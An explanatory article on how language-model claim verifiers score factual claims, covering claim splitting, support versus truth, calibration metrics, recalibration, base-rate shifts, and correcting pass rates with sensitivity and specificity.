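# Language models as claim checkers: how well their factuality scores match true error rates, and what conformal methods can guarantee

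## What a claim verifier does and what calibration means

A claim verifier is a model that reads a short factual statement and returns either a verdict or a number expressing how likely the statement is to be true. It usually checks text written by a language model. Such text presents accurate and invented details in the same tone, and there is far too much of it for people to check, so developers use a second model or ask the same model again. The score, usually between 0 and 1, looks like a probability, but readers cannot always treat it as one, and researchers disagree about what to do when they can't.

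### One biography, eight claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid fact-checkers to compare the results with Wikipedia. A sentence in the generated biography of Ylona Garcia, a Filipino-Australian singer and actress, says that she has appeared on television and names three programmes. The sentence is only partly right. About 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for the study mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would often be wrong about part of it. The Garcia sentence can be split into eight claims.

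| Claim | Fact-checkers' label | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia has appeared in various TV shows | Supported | 0.97 |
| She has appeared in *ASAP* | Supported | 0.92 |
| *ASAP* stands for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported | 0.88 |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported | 0.95 |
| She has appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported | 0.55 |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant | 0.91 |
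| She has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported | 0.81 |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant | 0.93 |

The labels are real. The scores are made up, to show how the rest of the procedure runs.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time, and it can make mistakes before any checking starts. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) requires each claim to be understandable without the neighbouring sentences, with no unresolved pronouns. The splitter must also keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one can change the claim's meaning. It sees only the answer, so that the evidence cannot influence how it words the claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) screened statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and discarded roughly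 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify as they stood. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", in which it is unclear what "this" refers to.

Even the number of claims depends on who splits the text, and this affects any figure for the share of claims that are true. Human annotators in the *FActScore* study split the model's proposed claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Two of the four supported claims about Garcia are really about *ASAP*, and easy claims like these raise the average without adding information about her.

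*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. The splitter turns a sentence into claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$. For each claim $c_i$, a retrieval module queries a source such as Wikipedia or a web search engine and returns a set of snippets $E_i$. The verifier reads $c_i$ and $E_i$ and labels the claim "supported" or "not supported", and a last step combines the verdicts. Some verifiers skip retrieval and rely on what the model learned in training.

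Methods differ in how they combine the verdicts, and the choice matters. Min and colleagues take the share of claims that the source supports. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* is stricter and flags the whole answer if even one claim is unfaithful. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, each independently true with probability 0.95. Its expected score under the first rule is 95%, but the chance that it contains no false claims is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%.

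A system can edit the text instead of grading it, by deleting every claim that scores below some threshold and having a model write up the rest. A threshold of 0.85 removes both unsupported claims about Garcia. A threshold of 0.80 keeps the unsupported claim that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, while 0.90 removes both unsupported claims but also the correct expansion of *ASAP*. All three thresholds keep the two claims marked irrelevant, and one high enough to remove them, such as 0.94, would also delete the supported claim that she appeared in *ASAP*. The fact-checkers marked the two claims irrelevant because each elaborates on an appearance that Wikipedia does not support, so there is no reason to mention the programme once the appearance is deleted. A verifier that scores claims one at a time cannot detect this, so with a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90 the edited biography would say that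 *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show without connecting it to Garcia.

### Supported by a source, or true

The fact-checkers' labels record whether Wikipedia supports a claim, but a supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true.

Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the wider web for each. Three turned out to have support there. One was that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir called *Cut*. The checkers had not found the book in Wikipedia, but Google Books lists it. So a true claim had counted as an error. (Wardere's Wikipedia article lists the memoir today, and the same check would now give the opposite label, although nothing about the book has changed.)

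Conversely, a source can support a false claim. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table of the dukes dates the title to 1492. A verifier that retrieves the table and approves the 1492 date is working as designed. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how a search that stops at the first supporting evidence can mislead.

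Such cases are common enough to matter. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used a language-model tool to flag 44 as possibly inconsistent, and confirmed by hand that 23 of them contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%), which is a lower bound because the tool misses some contradictions. They also examined FEVEROUS, a widely used set of claims with labels based on Wikipedia. Other Wikipedia text contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, so the label for those claims depended on which article served as evidence. Neither figure is a rate of falsehood, because a contradiction does not show which side is wrong. But both are evidence against an explicit assumption in the *FActScore* definition that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict.

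Verifiers test for support rather than truth mainly because people can check support. Min and colleagues argue that the standard should be a source the end user trusts, and they don't try to settle what is absolutely true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, define a correct output as one that follows from a chosen reference, which can be anything from the Wikipedia pages on a topic to "all facts accessible via Google". Experts, crowd workers or an automated checker can judge whether the output follows. A guarantee of "correctness" is therefore only as reliable as the reference and the judge.

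Some labels stay debatable even when the reference is fixed. Seo and colleagues ask verifiers to label each statement as attributable to the document or not attributable, and the second label includes contradiction. A claim therefore gets the same label whether the document refutes it or never mentions it. In one of their examples, the label depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club, which the document does not make clear. A model that has learned they are the same will reasonably label the statement attributable, while a human annotator who does not know this may disagree.

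Support is the right target for someone who wants a biography that agrees with Wikipedia, but it is a proxy for someone who wants to know whether Garcia was in the programme. The proxy is usually good for well-documented people and weaker for obscure people. Most published accuracy figures for verifiers measure how well they judge support.

### What a black box leaves available

Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid interface that gives no access to their weights or internal states. Users can still get scores from these black-box models in several ways.

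The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, prompted verifiers for either a number between 0 and 1 or a yes/no verdict, with and without reference text, and compared a single run with an average over five. Averaging turns yes/no verdicts into a score, but a coarse one, because five verdicts can produce only six different values.

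A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some interfaces also reveal these probabilities. A user can then ask "True or False?" and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Min and colleagues did this where the probabilities were available and used the written answer for ChatGPT, which did not expose them. Some newer models have the same limitation. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models and could not obtain token probabilities for Llama 4.

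Repeated sampling needs no such access. The user puts the original request to the model again, $m$ times, and checks how far each new response $y_j$ backs the claim $c$. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues recommend as a default, the score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, c),$$

where $p_e(y_j, c)$ is a second model's estimate of the probability that $y_j$ entails $c$. If eight of ten fresh biographies clearly put Garcia in *ASAP* and the other two leave it out, the claim scores about 0.8. What this measures is consistency. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten biographies gives the mistake a score near 1.

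A score of 0.8 might be a number the model wrote down, four yes answers out of five, the probability the model gave the word "True", or the rate of agreement among samples. None of these procedures guarantees that 80% of the claims with that score are true.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $s_i$ for the score of claim $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A verifier is calibrated if, for every score $p$ that it gives,

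$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p.$$

Of the claims that score 0.9, nine in ten are true, and likewise at every other value. Real data seldom contain enough claims at any exact score to test this directly, so researchers sort the claims into groups with similar scores. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ claims, with average score $\bar{s}_b$ and observed share of true claims $\bar{y}_b$, the expected calibration error is

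$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert.$$

Suppose a verifier scores 100 claims at 0.9, of which 70 are true, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are true. The score is 0.20 higher than the fraction of true claims in the first group and equal to it in the second. Each group holds half of the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

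A verifier that instead gave all 200 claims a score of 0.65 would have a perfect ECE of 0, because 130 of them (65%) are true. But it would be useless for choosing among the claims, because they would all have the same score.

What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones whatever the numerical values of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one true claim and one false claim at random, with scores $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$. Then

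$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

A value of 1 means that every true claim outranks every false one, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared distance between score and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. The table applies all three measures to the same 200 claims under four ways of scoring them.

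| Scores given to the 200 claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to one group, 0.6 to the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 to one group, 0.6 to the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 to every claim | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 to every true claim, 0.50 to every false one | 0.49 or 0.14 | 0.244 | 1 |

The Brier score, which one might expect to expose the constant verifier, prefers it to the original one. The reason is visible when the score is taken apart. If all the claims in a group share one score, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of true claims, then

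$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2.$$

The first term is 0.2275 for any verifier on these claims. The middle term is a penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.02 for the original verifier. The last term is a credit for telling the groups apart. It is only 0.0025 here because the groups are similar, with 70% of claims true in one and 60% in the other. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.7 removes the penalty and leaves the credit, the order of the claims and the AUROC unchanged.

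The verifier in the bottom row of the table is the opposite of the constant verifier. Its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.51 would remove every false claim and keep every true one. The row has two ECE values because ECE depends on how the scores are grouped. If the two scores are in separate groups, the ECE is 0.49. If they are in the same group, as they would be if the scale were divided into tenths, it drops to 0.14 because the errors on true and false claims partly cancel. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same grouping.

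Bouchard and colleagues tested a scorer that resembles that bottom row, but with far weaker discrimination. It uses PageRank, an algorithm for finding the central points of a network, which in this case links claims to the sampled responses that entail them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to questions about science and geography, it had the highest AUROC of all the claim scorers, though only about 0.67. Its ECE was above 0.6 in every setting. PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the points in the network, so each claim's score is small even when most claims are true. Poorly calibrated scorers in the study were still useful as filters. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. This filtering used only the order of the scores.

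### Three ways to use the score

Some researchers treat the score as a flawed probability and try to improve it with better verifiers, better prompts and numerical adjustment until nine in ten claims scored 0.9 are true. Others treat it as an instrument reading. They measure on a labelled sample what share of true claims the verifier passes (its sensitivity) and what share of false ones it catches (its specificity), then use these rates to correct its totals. A third approach, which Mohri and Hashimoto turned into a working method, uses the score only to rank claims. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction then sets a cut-off at which a chosen share of responses contains no false claim.

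These views differ on four questions. The first is how large the gap is between scores and true frequencies. If it is small and stable, there is little reason not to read the score as a probability. The second is where the true labels come from. Correcting totals and setting cut-offs both require claims that someone has already marked true or false, and a labeller who consults a single source can get a case like Wardere's memoir wrong. The third is whether a cut-off that works on average also works for obscure subjects. It may not, since the share of supported claims in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as their subjects became rarer. The fourth is how much useful text remains after claims are deleted. A response with every claim deleted contains no false claims, and Chen and colleagues point out that the usual measure of factuality counts it as a success.

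## Reading the verifier's score as a probability

A verifier's score is worth calibrating until it behaves like a probability, because a probability can be combined with the losses from each possible action to choose between them. Suppose an editor loses 50 units by publishing a false claim, 5 by deleting a true one and 1 by paying somebody to check. If a claim is true with probability $p$, the expected loss is $50(1-p)$ from publishing, $5p$ from deleting and 1 from checking. The editor should publish above 0.98, delete below 0.2 and pay for a check in between. A hobby site that loses only 5 units from a false claim, with the other losses unchanged, can use the same scores but should publish anything above 0.8. A pass/fail verdict has one set of losses built into it, and a ranking shows which claim to check first but not where to stop checking.

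Adding the error probabilities of an article's claims also gives the expected number of false claims. An article with 30 claims, each true with probability 0.95, contains 1.5 false claims on average, whether or not the errors are independent.

All of this depends on calibration. If claims scored 0.98 are true only 90% of the time, the editor who publishes them loses 5 units per claim on average, compared with 1 unit for checking each claim.

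### Cascades and abstention

In a cascade, a cheap verifier judges every claim and an expensive one judges only those on which the cheap one is unsure. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested one on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The cheap verifier was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. The expensive one was GPT-6 Astra, which costs 187 times as much per claim. (Both authors work for a company that sells claim verification. They released their predictions and code.)

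| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, about 30% of claims escalated | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| About 31% escalated at random | 73.4% | not reported | $2.81 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here averaged again over 11 datasets. The cascade appeared to match the expensive model's accuracy at a third of the price, but 495 claims are too few to separate any of the accuracy figures in the table. In the last row, choosing the claims to escalate at random did about as well, so the saving may not come from using the probability. The cascade also let through more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra did.

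The probability added so little because a cascade needs a score that separates the verifier's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and Jev's score did this with an AUROC of only 0.722. It was better at separating supported from unsupported claims, with an AUROC of 0.868. Some of Jev's mistakes carried high confidence. Of the claims to which it gave a probability of about 0.05, 29% were in fact supported, yet a gate would accept its "unsupported" verdict on them. A router that escalated exactly Jev's mistakes would have reached 82.9%, so there is plenty of room for a better score.

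The same probability was much more useful for deciding when to abstain. When Do Rosario and Atef accepted only Jev's most confident verdicts, it answered 35% of the claims, leaving the other 65% to be handled some other way. Of the answered claims that Jev called supported, 97.1% were, up from 84.1% when all verdicts were accepted.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) reports results for a GPT-5.4 agent with search tools that could answer "uncertain" instead of true or false. The agent answered "uncertain" on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. When the same model simply searched the web and answered every claim, it was right on 97.9% of all 95. Both systems made two mistakes, but the agent also left six claims unanswered. The benchmark was probably too easy to show what abstention is worth, since GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% without tools.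 The result is also only indirect evidence about scores, because the agent chose "uncertain" directly, without comparing a probability with a threshold.

### Where the numbers come from

Some methods score how likely the claim is to be true, while others score how likely the verdict is to be correct. If a verifier labels a claim false with 90% confidence, the claim's score is 0.1. This conversion works for the methods below whenever there are only two possible verdicts.

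*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability" for a confidence that the model writes out as part of its answer. The study fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this on elementary mathematics problems, and the stated confidences stayed reasonably calibrated on types of problem not in the training set. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for their confidence without this fine-tuning. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, against 0.140 for the share of ten repeated samples that gave the same answer. On science exam questions, the stated confidence was hardly better than that share (0.234 against 0.256) until the prompt required four guesses with a probability for each, which cut the ECE to 0.065. The idea came from the finding that people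 are less overconfident when they have to think of alternatives. Reasoning step by step before stating the confidence did not help.

Those models are now old, and the questions had short answers. On harder material, the simple stated number does badly even with newer models, as the results below for Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency show.

**The probability of the word "true".** *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines P(True) as the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration considerably but discrimination much less. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers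 were short. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, because they tend to rate what they have just produced as plausible.

GPT-6 Astra's interface does not reveal the token probabilities that this method needs. One replacement is Jev's approach, in which the provider builds the probability into the product as a distribution over a declared list of verdicts. This does not guarantee that the probability is accurate, and Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) on the 495 claims was 0.099.

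*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scored each sentence of a GPT-3 biography by checking its agreement with 20 newly generated biographies of the same person. One version used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another, and averaged the probabilities that the new biographies contradicted the sentence. Another version asked a language model whether each new biography supported the sentence, and counted "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. If a new biography doesn't mention what the sentence claims, the language-model version counts the omission against the sentence. The NLI version discards the "neither" category and rescales the other two, so its result for that biography depends on the relative size of two small probabilities.

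A simpler variant based on word sequences still serves as a benchmark, for example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). The claim-level entailment score that Bouchard and colleagues recommend for practical use is a direct successor. It works on single claims instead of sentences and counts only positive support.

To catch mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, *SAC3* (2023) also reworded the question and compared answers from a second model. Mistakes that depend on the question's wording or on one model's training may then show up as disagreement, but mistakes that both models share will not.

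**Entailment against evidence.** The same kind of NLI model can compare the claim with retrieved passages instead of more generated text. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) scores the claim against every passage, takes the highest entailment and contradiction values, and combines them with four other signals, such as whether the cited passages are the ones that support the claim. It uses hand-set weights of 0.6 for the strongest entailment and 0.2 for the average entailment over the best six passages, with a deduction when contradiction exceeds entailment and smaller amounts for the rest. The total can range from below 0 up to 1, so it is not a probability until a separate step, described below, converts it.

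### Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency

Developers can combine several signals into one score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, January 2026) presents one such score, usually shortened to PCC. Before the model searches for any evidence, PCC estimates how likely the model's verdict on a claim is to be right.

The first ingredient is certainty. The model judges the claim, and the program adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" ($p_T$) and all that mean "false" ($p_F$). Certainty is

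$$\tau(c) = \lvert p_T - p_F \rvert,$$

except that it is set to 1 when the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict.

The second ingredient is consistency. The model writes $K$ explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and another $K$ on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then estimates the probability of contradiction for every pair with one explanation from each side, in both orders, and

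$$\gamma(c) = 1 - \text{the average probability of contradiction}.$$

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will write that the capital is Canberra whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, so its explanations agree and $\gamma$ is high. A model that hasn't learned the answer will follow the assumption, arguing for Sydney in one case and against it in the other. The test is limited because $\gamma$ will also be high for a model that has firmly learned a wrong answer.

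PCC is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller one. Certainty of 0.9 with consistency of 0.3 gives 0.45.

Wang and colleagues tested the score with five models on three datasets: 187 expert-written scientific claims (SciFact), claims from language-model output that need world knowledge to check (FELMWK), and 190 claims that each require linking four pieces of evidence (HoVER). The table gives each score's ECE, averaged over the five models.

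| Score | SciFact | FELMWK | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.420 |
| Certainty alone | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.390 |
| Consistency alone | 0.212 | 0.227 | 0.254 |
| PCC | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.274 |

PCC beat stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest relative improvements roughly halved the error, for example from 0.394 to 0.208 for GPT-4o-mini on HoVER. PCC had the lowest ECE in only five of the 15 combinations, though Wang and colleagues write that it has the lowest in nearly all settings. Consistency alone was lowest in nine and certainty in one. Averaged over all 15, PCC and consistency are tied at 0.23.

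This matters for black-box models. The method as published cannot run on an interface like GPT-6 Astra's because certainty needs token probabilities. Consistency needs only text and seems to provide most of the benefit, though it requires $2K$ extra explanations per claim. But an average gap of 0.23 is still far too large for the editor with the 0.98 threshold.

The system then uses the score to decide how hard to look for evidence. If certainty and consistency are both high, it answers from memory. If the model is certain but inconsistent, the system searches for evidence on the point where the model's explanations conflict most. If the model is consistent but uncertain, the system first writes down what information is missing and then searches for it. If both values are low, it starts a longer, repeated search. On HoVER with GPT-4o, this method reached an F1 score for false claims (the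 harmonic mean of precision and recall in finding them) of 0.76, up from 0.66 for FIRE, an earlier fact-checker that uses stated confidence to decide whether to keep searching. Wang and colleagues report this 15.2% gain in their summary, but another baseline, SAFE, had already reached 0.68. The most striking change was with a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whose F1 on FELMWK rose from 0.23 to 0.66. In a few cases F1 fell, for instance from 0.57 to 0.53 for Mistral-7B on SciFact.

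Better search could explain some of these gains. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran PCC with FIRE's search module, so that only the confidence signal differed, and PCC still outperformed FIRE with both models they tried.

### Recalibration on labelled claims

A verifier's overconfidence often follows a regular pattern, which makes it easy to correct. The developer takes a sample of claims that people have marked true or false and fits a map from each score to how often claims with that score are true. Three kinds of map are standard. Here $\ell(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$ is the log-odds of a score $s$, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

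Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, giving $\sigma(\ell(s)/T)$. With $T = 2.5$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a score of 0.5 does not change. Kadavath and colleagues found that this value largely corrected a model's scores on three different evaluations. The model had looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that rewards answers people prefer. But temperature can only move scores towards 0.5 or away from it. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence on science questions from 0.201 to 0.084, but ChatGPT's P(True) still had an ECE of 0.47 on questions about common misconceptions.

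Logistic calibration adds a shift, $\sigma(a\,\ell(s) + b)$, so it can also correct scores that are too high or too low across the whole scale. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula. If 62% of the claims scored 0.6 are true but only 58% of an equal number scored 0.7 are, it merges the two groups and gives both 0.60. It can fit an irregular curve, but it needs more labels to avoid overfitting.

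The same idea works when a model expresses its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues had models choose phrases such as "almost certain", and first converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. When they instead used the measured accuracy of the answers given with each phrase, ChatGPT's ECE on the misconception questions fell from 0.306 to 0.125.

As long as $a$ is positive, none of these maps reverses the order of two claims, so they add no discrimination.

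The calibrator in R2VC can do slightly more because it has more than one input. For each claim, the system writes 16 candidate verdicts from different selections of the retrieved passages. A logistic regression estimates the probability that each candidate is right from seven features: the verifier's combined score, the average token log-probability, the share of candidates that agree, the number of passages, the length of the explanation, and two checks on labels and citations. Dixit and Pandey fitted the regression on 10,000 held-out examples from VitaminC, a dataset of claims built from Wikipedia edits, and used it on FEVER, an older benchmark of claims about Wikipedia. If the best candidate's estimated probability is below 0.60, the system answers "uncertain".

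On FEVER, removing the calibrator raised the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.161 and the ECE from 0.0125 to 0.0312. Accuracy also fell, from 84.7% to 77.5%, because the calibrated confidence also helps determine the verdict. So a calibrator fitted on one dataset also worked on another, although both datasets draw on Wikipedia and their claims are similar in style.

The VitaminC figures are less trustworthy. Dixit and Pandey fine-tuned the verdict model on all of VitaminC, including the test part, so their 99.8% accuracy there is not a fair test. The calibrator had not seen the 10,000 examples before, but the model whose confidence it was trained to assess had. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. With that accuracy and an ECE of 0.008, the Brier score as defined earlier should be around 0.01, but they report 0.073.

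They also read 250 of the system's errors. The most confident ones came from retrieval, typically when the system had found a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The passages then fit the claim or clearly conflict with it, and all seven of the calibrator's features look normal. A calibrator can lower its confidence in cases that its features distinguish, but none of these features shows that a page is about the wrong person or thing.

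### When the share of true claims changes

A calibrated score depends on an assumption about how common true claims are. If a developer fits the calibration map when 80% of claims are true, then switches to a better text generator and 98% are true, a score of 0.80 may no longer mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being true.

Let $\pi$ be the old share of true claims and $\pi'$ the new one. If the verifier behaves as before within the true claims, and as before within the false ones, Bayes' rule gives

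$$\frac{P'(\text{true} \mid s)}{P'(\text{false} \mid s)} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The share of true claims was 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and is now 98% (odds of 49 to 1), so the correction multiplies the score's odds by 12.25. The corrected odds are 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98, which equals the new share of true claims. This is because a score of 0.80 gives no evidence either way when 80% of claims are true, and without evidence a claim is exactly as likely to be true as the average claim.

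| Score, calibrated when 80% of claims were true | Probability if 98% are true | Probability if 16% are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.48 |

The last column corresponds to the drop between ChatGPT's biographies of well-known and obscure people. After a change of that size, a claim scored 0.95 is slightly more likely to be false than true. Such variation is not unusual. In the sample that Do Rosario and Atef used, 41 of 45 claims were supported in one dataset and 7 of 45 in another.

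Defenders of the probability view reasonably reply that the error is known and can be corrected. A developer who knows the new share of true claims can apply the formula directly by adding a constant to the log-odds of every score. The developer can estimate that share from a modest random sample of labelled claims. If 98% of claims are true, an estimate from 400 labels will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points. Alternatively, the developer can weight the old labelled examples to match the new proportions, or refit the map on new ones.

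The reply works only if the formula's assumption holds, and I think whatever usually changes the base rate also makes that assumption less likely to hold.

A better generator removes the crude mistakes first, so the false claims that remain are more plausible and get higher scores than false claims used to. If a score of 0.80 is now three times as common among false claims as it was, a claim with that score has a corrected probability of 0.94 of being true instead of 0.98, and such claims should contain about three times as many errors as the formula predicts.

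Kadavath and colleagues describe a shift that no such correction could fix. They trained a model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were very well calibrated on trivia, its training task. On the task of supplying the last word of a passage, they were uniformly too low, and the AUROC was only 0.61. Training on several tasks, including that one, raised it to 0.85. A change in base rate doesn't affect AUROC, so the original predictor must have responded differently to the new questions. Only new labels could reveal that, and labeling is an inefficient way to learn about errors when 98% of claims are true, because 400 claims include only about eight false ones.

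### What readers make of a displayed confidence

In the uses described so far, a program acts on the probability. Developers can also show it to readers, who may interpret it differently.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. These differences matter because a reader who thinks "85% confident" means the answer has already been checked has no reason to check it again.

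In the experiment that followed, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and it came with no indicator, with sources, or with high or low confidence shown in one of several formats, such as a percentage (85% or 30%). People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). Initial trust was lower with percentages than with any other format, and significantly lower than with plain "high" and "low" labels, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred numbers. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

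In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who checked claims with the help of an AI system were more confident in their own decisions when the system's certainty was high.

When the truth came out, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for probabilities, because a display that deliberately shows 0.7 for claims that are true 85% of the time is miscalibrated. Readers who act on it will waste effort checking claims that are right.

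The experiment can't show whether calibrated probabilities help readers. Correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to carry a high-confidence indicator, so the indicator gave no information about correctness. Each person also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how much to rely on the indicator. A test of calibrated scores would have to show people many answers, with confidence scores that matched how often the answers were correct, and measure whether people checked the answers most likely to be wrong.

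## Treating the verifier as an instrument with measured errors

A developer choosing between two models usually wants to know what share of each model's claims is false, which can be estimated without a trustworthy probability for any single claim. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how common a disease is using a test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms. They can't tell which positive results are wrong, but if they know how often the test errs in each direction, they can calculate the share of people who are ill from the share of positive results.

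A verifier can serve as the test once people have measured its sensitivity and specificity on a labelled sample. Its scores don't need to be calibrated, because they only determine whether each claim passes or fails.

### Correcting the pass rate

Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true, $Se$ the verifier's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The verifier passes a share $Se$ of the true claims and, by mistake, a share $1 - Sp$ of the false ones. Its pass rate is therefore

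$$r = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, so it rejects 5% of true claims and passes 40% of false ones. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the pass rate is $0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.84$, and the verifier labels 16% of the claims false.

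| Claims that are false | Claims the verifier reports as false |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 6.1% |
| 0% | 5% |

A model with 2% false claims has a tenth the error rate of one with 20%, but the reported rates differ only by a factor of 2.6. The verifier wrongly fails 5% of true claims, so the reported rate is at least 5%, and each extra point of false claims adds only 0.55 points. The correction removes both effects. For the better model it gives $(0.939 + 0.60 - 1)/0.55 = 0.98$, the correct share of true claims.

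*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uncorrected pass rate is too high for inaccurate models and too low for accurate ones. In this example, the verifier's two kinds of error cancel when 11.1% of claims are false. A developer who checked the verifier only on a model near that point would find almost no bias, but would then report three times the true rate of false claims for a model whose true rate is 2%.

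### How uncertain the corrected rate is

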